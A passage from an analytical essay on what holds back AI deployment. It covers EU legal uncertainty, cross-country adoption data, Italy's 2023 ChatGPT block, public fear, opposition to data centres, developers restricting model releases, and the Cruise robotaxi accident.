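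Doubt about what the law allows can stop a project even if complying costs nothing. Suppose, with invented figures, that a firm can spend €50,000 on an assistant that reads customer records and would earn €30,000 a year for three years once built. The firm expects its data-protection authority to decide in a year whether such assistants are lawful, and thinks the chances are even. If it builds now, it gains €40,000 if the assistant is ruled lawful and loses €20,000 if it has to shut the assistant down after a year, so the expected gain is €10,000. If it waits and builds only after a favourable ruling, the expected gain is €20,000, so it does better to wait even though building now would be worthwhile.

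Cheaper engineers would help this firm less than a quick legal answer would. Even if they cut the cost of the assistant to €35,000, waiting would be worth slightly more than building at once (€27,500 against €25,000). Building at once is better only if the assistant costs less than the €30,000 it earns in its first year.

The Omnibus mainly addresses cost, by giving firms more time before they have to pay for compliance. It would reduce legal uncertainty only if the missing standards appeared well before December 2027.

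### Large firms fear a breach more than unclear rules

Among firms that considered AI, legal worries are second only to a lack of expertise, and in large firms the gap is small. Markeviciute reports that, of all firms with 250 or more employees, 10.3% cite a lack of expertise, 9.3% worry about breaching data protection and 8.1% find the legal consequences unclear. These figures are the best evidence that law is a serious obstacle, since large firms have the most customer data and the most to lose from a fine.

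These figures are again shares of all large firms, only about 16% of which have considered AI without adopting it. Within that group, roughly 59% cite data protection and 51% cite unclear legal consequences, compared with 53% and 54% for firms of all sizes. Large firms therefore seem a little less unsure than other firms about what the law says, probably because they employ lawyers, but somewhat more worried about breaking it. A clearer AI Act would help them less than it would help a small firm with no legal staff.

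Worry about data is also common among Danish firms, which use AI more than any others in the EU. *Halvdelen af virksomhederne anvender kunstig intelligens i 2025*, a survey by the employers' association Dansk Industri with 431 replies from December 2024, found that the biggest barriers for firms that used AI or expected to were data security and a lack of knowledge and experience. Data security is partly a technical matter, not only a legal one. Firms that didn't expect to start using AI most often said it wasn't relevant to them.

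### The same law in Denmark and Romania

In 2025, 42% of firms with ten or more employees in Denmark used AI, compared with 5.2% in Romania. The Brussels Times reports 35% for Sweden, 8.5% for Bulgaria and 8.4% for Poland. The AI Act and the GDPR apply in all five countries, so EU law can't explain why the share of firms using AI is eight times as high in Denmark as in Romania.

The timing doesn't suggest that the law has held firms back much either. The share of Danish firms using AI rose from 15% in 2023 to 59% in 2026, according to B.T.'s *Danske virksomheder bruger i stigende grad kunstig intelligens* (2026). During those years the EU adopted the AI Act and began to apply it.

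EU law could still lower adoption everywhere, and Denmark might have reached 70% without it. The law also differs somewhat in practice, because each country has its own data-protection authority and some are stricter than others. The same rule may be harder on a small firm without a lawyer, and some countries have more small firms.

Bulgaria's AI adoption rates by firm size give a rough check on whether having a legal department helps. The AI Council at BCCI lists rates of 7.2% for firms with 10 to 49 employees, 13.3% for those with 50 to 249, and 26.2% for larger ones. The EU figures are 17.0%, 30.4% and 55.0%. Bulgarian firms reach between 42% and 48% of the EU rate in every size class. Those large enough to have legal departments are therefore almost as far behind as those without. Bulgarian firms that considered AI also cite unclear legal consequences slightly less often than the EU average,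 at 50.3%.

Most small and medium-sized Danish firms that use AI make only limited use of it. *SMV'er og kunstig intelligens* (2026), a survey that the Danish Business Promotion Board (Danmarks Erhvervsfremmebestyrelse) ran in autumn 2025, found that 44% of these firms used AI tools but only 10% had introduced them systematically or built their own. Some 84% reported obstacles such as missing knowledge, experience and skills. The law might matter more for systematic use, where firms connect AI to customer data, than for a chatbot subscription. Comparisons of adoption rates between countries wouldn't show that difference.

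### Europe and the United States

The United States has no federal law like the AI Act or the GDPR, so comparing it with the EU should show the effect of EU law, but the official figures on firms' AI use are hard to compare. The overall rates for 2025 were close, at 20% in the EU and 18% in the United States, though Eurostat leaves out the smallest firms. Among firms with 250 or more employees, the EU rate was 55% in 2025, while the American rate was still about 41% in autumn 2026. This gap probably comes from the survey questions rather than a real European lead, since the Census Bureau asks only about the past two weeks.

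*AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) uses data on more than 12,000 firms from the European Investment Bank's investment survey, which allows a direct comparison because it asks firms in the EU and the United States the same questions. Sweden and the Netherlands match American adoption rates, according to Gizchina's news summary of the paper, *AI is affecting productivity and jobs in Europe* (2026). If that is right, firms can reach the American level under EU law. The rest of the EU is behind, but those countries also differ from Sweden in income, skills and industry.

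American companies that sell in Europe may be following some of the EU AI Act's rules at home, which would hide part of the law's effect in a comparison with the US. Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026) reports that, in a Thomson Reuters Foundation study of the public disclosures of 2,973 companies worldwide, 47% of those that cited the Act had their head offices outside the EU. The overlap in rules probably matters for multinationals and hardly at all for local businesses.

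American firms worry about privacy too, as the North Carolina answers show. European firms would still worry about customer data if the GDPR were repealed, because customers can leave a firm that leaks their records.

European firms could also be waiting for products that suppliers release late because of the law. The Next Web mentions industry analyses in which EU and British developers blame the Act for launch delays in nearly six in ten cases. It doesn't name the analyses, and developers who want lighter rules have a reason to blame the Act. Still, such a delay wouldn't show up as a legal worry in Eurostat's survey, because the customer would just see no suitable product.

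### Which laws go with lower use

The closest thing to a measured effect of regulation comes from Cette and colleagues' study of Eurostat data. Because countries differ in too many ways for a simple comparison, they compared industries within each country. If heavy regulation of digital markets holds AI back, industries that depend on digital technology should lag further behind other industries in heavily regulated countries than in lightly regulated ones.

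Two kinds of law that have nothing to do with AI are also linked to lower use of it. Where rules make it hard to hire and fire, fewer firms use AI in industries with high staff turnover, perhaps because those firms can't easily reorganise their work around it. Where rules limit competition among suppliers such as energy, telecoms and business services, industries that buy a lot from them use AI less, perhaps because they pay higher prices for those inputs.

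Cette and colleagues measured these policies before the period they studied, so wider use of AI can't have caused the rules. But countries with heavy rules may differ in other ways that matter most to the same industries. The policy data also predate the AI Act. The method relies on differences in rules between countries, so it can't measure the effect of a law that is the same across the EU.

Their results on firms' legal worries, described earlier, are less direct but more recent. The link between those worries and lower AI use disappeared in 2025, the first year any part of the Act applied.

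The postponement will make a better test possible. From December 2027, firms that use AI to choose job applicants will face new duties that do not apply to firms using it to write advertisements. If the Act seriously holds firms back, the use of AI in hiring should slow in the EU as that date approaches, compared with its use in advertising and its use in hiring in the United States.

### When Italy blocked ChatGPT

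Law has abruptly cut off access to a language model at least once. On 31 March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ordered a block on ChatGPT, saying that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models. The authority gave no warning, according to *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues. It let the service return on 28 April, after OpenAI responded to its concerns. Because the block was sudden and its reasons were unrelated to the Italian economy, researchers could compare Italy with its neighbours before and after.

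In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) followed about 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria and France. In the first two working days of Italy's block on ChatGPT, Italian users who belonged to an organisation were about 50% less likely to release a new version of their software. The gap had gone by the third working day.

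The 50% estimate is uncertain. On a normal day 2.4% of these users released anything, and the block cut that share by an estimated 1.2 percentage points, but the margin of error runs from a 9% fall to a 91% fall. There was no reliable change in three other measures of the same users' activity, or in any measure for users without an organisation.

Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). They added Spain to the comparison and followed more than 36,000 users for four working days before the block and four after. Overall output didn't change reliably, but Italian users became about a third less likely to close an issue (a reported fault or task). Less experienced users were about 10% more active for two days. One possible explanation is that ChatGPT had been giving beginners faulty code that took time to correct. The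 researchers also mention that it may simply have been a distraction.

Users got around the block within days. On the first working day, the share of Google searches in Italy about virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location, rose by 52 percentage points on Google's scale. Use of hard-to-detect connections to Tor, a network that hides its users' identity, rose by about 9% over the week. Employees were less able to use VPNs because many companies forbid them on work computers, but programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology.

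A longer study, *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), found a larger loss. It compared 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal during the eight weeks before the block, the four weeks of the block and the four weeks after. Losing ChatGPT cut Italian users' output by 6.4% and their use of new programming languages by 8.4%. Bonabi and colleagues argue that a few days are too short to see such effects, since software takes weeks to design, write and test. That seems plausible. The four-day study's results are consistent with a fall of at most about 4% in its own measure of output, so the loss probably built up later. The two studies also measure output differently, which may explain some of the gap.

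*The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025) reports that financial analysts' forecasts became less accurate during the block and that the gap between buying and selling prices of shares widened, a sign of a less efficient market. Bertomeu and colleagues found that the shares of Italian firms more exposed to generative AI underperformed by about 8.7%, according to Mirova's summary of the paper. One lost month can't explain a difference that large, because losing a whole month's profit would reduce the value of a company worth 15 years of its profits by only about 0.6%. Investors may have feared a much longer ban, or something else may have hurt the same firms.

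People have got around bans in other countries too. *Where there's a will there's a way* (2024) used a program that detects ChatGPT's style in the abstracts of scientific papers, and found that ChatGPT use was more common in countries without legal access to it, such as China. Many scientists there write in English as a second language, which gives them an unusually strong reason to use ChatGPT.

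Italy's 2023 block on ChatGPT shows that law can be the main obstacle for a while, since use would have continued without it and people worked hard to get round it. The block is weak evidence about the AI Act, because the authority removed one product from everybody, whereas the Act leaves the products on sale and adds duties to some uses. Most Italian firms had not yet built ChatGPT into their regular work at the time, so the same block today would disrupt far more work.

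### Legal work needs experts too

Legal doubt and a lack of expertise overlap, and many firms in Eurostat's survey cite both. The Next Web quotes an OECD survey of small and medium-sized firms in which half named a skills shortage as their main barrier and 26% said they couldn't understand the digital rules they had to follow. These firms are complaining about the law, but they lack someone who can explain it.

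It is hard to find someone who can judge whether a customer-service assistant complies with the GDPR. That person has to know which records the model reads, what the supplier keeps and for how long, and whether a customer's name can appear in an answer to someone else. A lawyer who doesn't know how retrieval works can't find this out alone, and an engineer can't say whether the system is lawful. Part of C is therefore expert labour, so more people who understand both fields would lower C without any change in the law.

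A firm that buys a finished product avoids some of this legal work. The supplier can assess the product once and spread the cost over thousands of customers, who then have to check only their own use of it. A firm that builds its own system has to do the whole assessment and bear the full cost itself. Small firms therefore have one more reason to settle for a standard tool, even when a system connected to their own data would be worth more.

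## Whether public fear holds deployment back

Fear of AI can slow deployment even where deployment is legal. Fear mostly raises R, the expected losses in the rule for when a firm deploys. It affects a firm directly if customers refuse to deal with AI or workers refuse to use it. Fear can also limit the supply of AI if communities block data centres or developers hold back models they consider dangerous.

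### What Americans tell pollsters

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 American adults by the polling centre AP-NORC in late September 2026. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said too fast.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published two days after those interviews ended, found more pessimism. In that poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34% expected more good than harm, about the same as in March. It also found that 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

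Most of these questions are about how companies develop AI and what the government should do, and hardly any are about uses such as a bank answering its customers with a chatbot. When Quinnipiac asked what AI companies should do, 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans want slower development rather than a halt, and that they are hopeful about science but worried about jobs. Someone can hold any of these views and still use ChatGPT to write a letter.

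Firms' use of AI also kept growing while the public worried, with the Census Bureau's usage rate rising by almost eight percentage points in the year to November 2026. We would expect slower growth if fear were the main brake. This isn't conclusive, because better models may increase both use and fear, and use might have grown even faster if people had been less afraid.

### Workers use AI more and like it slightly less

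The best evidence on workers comes from the ECB's Consumer Expectations Survey, which reaches about 20,000 people a month in 11 euro-area countries. Cyprus Mail's *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study* reports that 26% of workers used AI on the job in 2024, 41% in 2025 and 52% in 2026. Those who use it do so about three days a week. Over the past year, the share of workers with a positive view of AI fell from 43% to 41%.

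The ECB's figure of 52% of workers may well agree with another EU survey that seems to give a lower rate. Politis' *AI Use Grows in Cyprus, 57% of Consumers on Board* reports that 35% of Cypriots used AI at work in March 2026, well above the EU average. That survey covers all consumers, including some without jobs. If six in ten of them work, the ECB's figure would be about 31% of all consumers.

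The American polls and the ECB survey cover different people, but Americans also use AI despite their worries about it. About 41% of American workers had used generative AI for work by November 2025, close to the euro-area figure for that year.

Worry doesn't stop most people from using AI at work, but they may not use it willingly. An employee may use AI because a manager expects it, or because colleagues who use it finish sooner. In the ECB's figures for 2026, 52% of workers used AI and 41% viewed it positively. Even if everyone with a positive view used it, at least 11% of workers used AI without viewing it positively, or about a fifth of users. The same calculation for 2025 gives a minimum of zero, because more workers viewed AI positively than used it. Some of the 11% may be neutral rather than afraid, and the figures don't show how many felt they had no choice.

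Pressure from managers probably doesn't fully explain why workers use AI. About 94% of those who used it, or 48.8% of all workers, said it saved them time. If many people were using AI only to please a manager, we would expect more of them to report no benefit. But a tool can save time for someone who would rather not use it, so this doesn't rule out pressure.

Workers who use AI under pressure are still using it, so in that sense fear isn't holding deployment back. But fear may make it harder to improve the tools and extend them to other tasks. The French laboratory's assistant improved because its users reported wrong answers and the team corrected them. A worker who expects to be replaced has little reason to report errors or to tell the employer which other tasks AI could take over. Nobody seems to have measured how often workers hold back in this way.

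About 48 in 100 workers don't use AI. About a third of them say it is irrelevant to their tasks, while others prefer their usual methods, doubt its accuracy, or have no access to it through their employer. Some 41% of non-users say they aren't interested, or about 20 in 100 of all workers. That is probably an upper limit on outright refusal, because a lack of interest isn't the same as fear. About half of workers said that better training and a better understanding of AI's uses would encourage them to adopt it, which points more to the mapping problem than to fear.

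Fear of losing a job to AI also seems to be partly fear about the economy. The ECB's economists found that workers who dislike AI expect higher unemployment and weaker income growth, and that fear of replacement rises when the job market looks worse. Although Dias da Silva and Weißler (2025) wrote in an earlier post on the same survey, *AI adoption and employment prospects*, that most workers didn't fear losing their jobs, a recession could change that.

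Organised workers can restrict AI where they have bargaining power. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for 148 days in 2023, and their new contract bars studios from making writers use AI. That limits deployment, but the contract covers only one trade, which has a strong union.

### Customers who would rather talk to a person

Customers can resist more easily, since they can go elsewhere. In a survey that the research firm Gartner published in 2024, 64% of customers said they would prefer companies not to use AI in customer service. Their most common worry was that it would become harder to reach a person.

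The experience of Klarna, a Swedish payments company, fits that worry. In early 2024 Klarna announced that its AI assistant was handling two thirds of its customer-service chats. A year later its chief executive said that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered, and Klarna began hiring again so that customers could always reach a person. Klarna kept the assistant, but customers' reluctance made the deployment more expensive because the company had to pay for both the assistant and the staff. Nubank also has support assistants in regular use.

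Customers' refusal to use AI services would affect ordinary firms most, but it is also the least documented way that public fear could hold deployment back. Nobody seems to count the AI services that firms have dropped or postponed for this reason, and a firm that gave up the idea at a planning meeting would leave no record. Records of data centres dropped or postponed because of public opposition are much better.

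### A data centre beside a battlefield

The Digital Gateway in Prince William County, Virginia, was once billed as the largest data-centre development in the world. Its opponents said it would include as many as 37 buildings on about 2,100 acres and need an estimated 3 to 6 gigawatts of power. All Virginia News' *Failed Digital Gateway data center project changed Northern Virginia’s future* (2026) puts the expected investment at $5 billion to $20 billion.

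The idea for the Digital Gateway data center project dates from late 2020, when landowners who wanted to sell to developers approached members of the county board. The board changed its land-use plan in November 2022 and approved the rezoning in December 2023, after a public hearing of about 27 hours. Residents, a homeowners' association and a trust that protects battlefields sued. A judge voided the rezoning in August 2025, and Virginia's Court of Appeals agreed in March 2026, because the county hadn't given the public proper notice. One of the two developers, Compass, had withdrawn by April. The other, QTS, ended the project on 2 July, according to Potomac Local News' *QTS Withdraws Supreme Court Appeal, Ending Proposed Digital Gateway Data Center Project* (2026).

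The opponents won in court on a point of procedure, but by then voters had removed the board members who supported the project. A lawyer at the National Trust for Historic Preservation said the new board wouldn't have approved it again.

The opponents objected to large buildings next to Manassas National Battlefield Park, new power lines, construction traffic and the loss of open land. Hardly any of the opposition came from fear of AI, and an enormous warehouse complex on the same site would have drawn most of the same objections. Elsewhere, concern about AI itself plays some part. Axios' *Local opposition creates roadblocks for AI boom* (2026) lists the possibility that AI will eliminate jobs among communities' worries, along with energy bills, noise and water use.

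### How much building the opposition stops

Data Center Watch, run by the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, counts data centre projects that local opposition blocks or delays. Relae, a climate company, counts only those that opposition stops. The figures below come from Axios, Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026), TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) and *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026).

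| Quarter | Who counted | What counts | US projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 20 | $96 billion |
| January to March 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| April to June 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| July to September 2026 | Relae | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |

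The last row isn't comparable with the others, but Relae counted only seven stopped projects in the same quarter of 2025, so cancellations have more than doubled to 16. Local governments formally refused seven of the 16 and banned four through zoning, and the developers withdrew the other five. TechSpot reports that the projects blocked or delayed between April and June were worth more than half as much as the large developments that Data Center Watch began tracking in that period.

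The $64 billion is about 30% of what Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent on capital investment in the same three months, but this comparison exaggerates the effect because developers would have spent the money over several years, and many will build somewhere else. John Dinsdale of Synergy Research Group told Northern Virginia Magazine that investment is moving inland, towards Texas and the Midwest. QTS, which Blackstone owns, is still investing $5 billion in central Virginia, according to Reuters' *Blackstone's QTS terminates Digital Gateway data center project in Virginia* (2026).

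Building hasn't slowed overall. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* notes that the record for a single data centre's power capacity has doubled every ten months. In July 2026 the research firm BloombergNEF raised its forecast of American data centres' power demand in 2035 by 83%, to 194 gigawatts. The increase alone equals 15 to 29 Digital Gateways. Inside Climate News, which reports the forecast, thinks such numbers defy common sense, partly because nearly every major project faces local opposition. If Inside Climate News is right, that opposition will matter more in the 2030s than it does now.

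Blocked data centers have probably had little effect on ordinary business use so far. Suppliers are already short of computing, and each blocked site makes the shortage a little worse, but higher computing prices would hardly affect a firm with one support assistant. They would matter to heavy users of agents and to the companies that train the most advanced models, which need the largest sites.

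### Models that developers hold back

AI companies also limit deployment themselves. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations, because the model was unusually good at hacking and those organisations could use it to secure their software. Most customers had to wait about two months, until 9 June, when the company released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. The announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, describes safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model.

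Anthropic went further on 30 November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and would not put new frontier models on general release until its filters against misuse improved. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days at the median. A delay at one company has little effect while its own smaller-scale research and its rivals' work continue.

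Moonshot, a Chinese company, weakened its model Kimi K3.1 Pro instead of delaying it. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training, which cut its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, and then released it.

Delays in releasing stronger models would not have held up the French laboratory, whose assistant ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, or the support assistant, which needs only an ordinary model. They matter more to firms that want AI agents to replace scarce engineers. Most agent runs failed the test at Oracle, so a better model could help considerably there. A developer that holds back a stronger model may therefore prolong a shortage of engineers.

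These decisions also reflect the developers' judgement of the risks more than public pressure, though developers and the public may be moving towards the same view. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) notes that leaders of the companies building the most advanced models have also called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up.

### Fear that acts through law

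The best argument that fear holds deployment back is that its largest effects are indirect, so nobody records them as fear. Voters who wouldn't give up ChatGPT can still vote for rules that limit AI. In the November 2026 midterm elections, voters in dozens of American cities approved limits or bans on data centres, according to AFP's *'We're not for sale'* (2026). State legislators filed more than 300 bills on data centres in the first six weeks of the year, Data Center Watch reports, and Maine came within one House vote of a statewide ban. *Voters’ data center backlash puts cities in the spotlight, experts say* (Lawrence, 2026) predicts that the vote will lead to more state rules.

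The public would also support rules on AI itself. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% backed independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development. Such standards would apply to developers and affect a furniture maker only through the models on sale. Rules on how firms use AI, like the AI Act's duties for recruitment, would affect it directly. So part of what firms call legal uncertainty may come from laws that public fear has already produced, or that firms expect it to produce.

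### Managers who never start

A manager who drops an AI project for fear of bad press doesn't have to say so, and might tick "data protection" or "not applicable" on a survey. In the ECB's survey of firms, distrust of AI results made up 13% of the answers, but fear of being blamed for those results wasn't an option. Of managers who don't use AI, 34% say they aren't interested in it, and the ECB's economists suggest this may be one reason about half of firms don't plan to pay for AI training. But managers as a group use AI more than most workers and have a more favourable view of it.

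Under the rule for when a firm deploys, a small rise in perceived risk can stop a project. In the earlier example, the project with better engineers had an expected value of €160,000 and cost €130,000, including €20,000 for R. Suppose the €20,000 stands for a 1% chance of an error that would cost the firm €2 million. If the manager reads about a disaster at another company and now puts the chance at 3%, R rises to €60,000 and the total cost to €170,000, so the firm drops the project even though the system hasn't changed. Expertise can offset some of this fear, because an engineer who could show the manager that the chance was still 1% would save the project.

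### After an accident

Self-driving cars give some idea of what a serious accident could do to AI deployment. In October 2023 a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors company, hit a woman in San Francisco whom another car had knocked into its path, and dragged her along the road. Three weeks later California suspended Cruise's permits, saying among other things that the company had misrepresented how safe its cars were. Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country, and General Motors gave up on robotaxis at the end of 2024.

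One accident ended Cruise's service, but the technology survived because Cruise's main rival, Waymo, kept growing. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several had driven into a construction closure. Waymo reported no collisions but paused freeway rides nationwide, according to Fortune. A week later, its cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

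A language model that caused a disaster might do more damage to the industry than Cruise did, because thousands of firms run their systems on the same few models. Regulators could suspend Cruise and let Waymo keep operating, but if they suspended a widely used model, every firm using it would lose it on the same day, as ChatGPT's users in Italy did in 2023.
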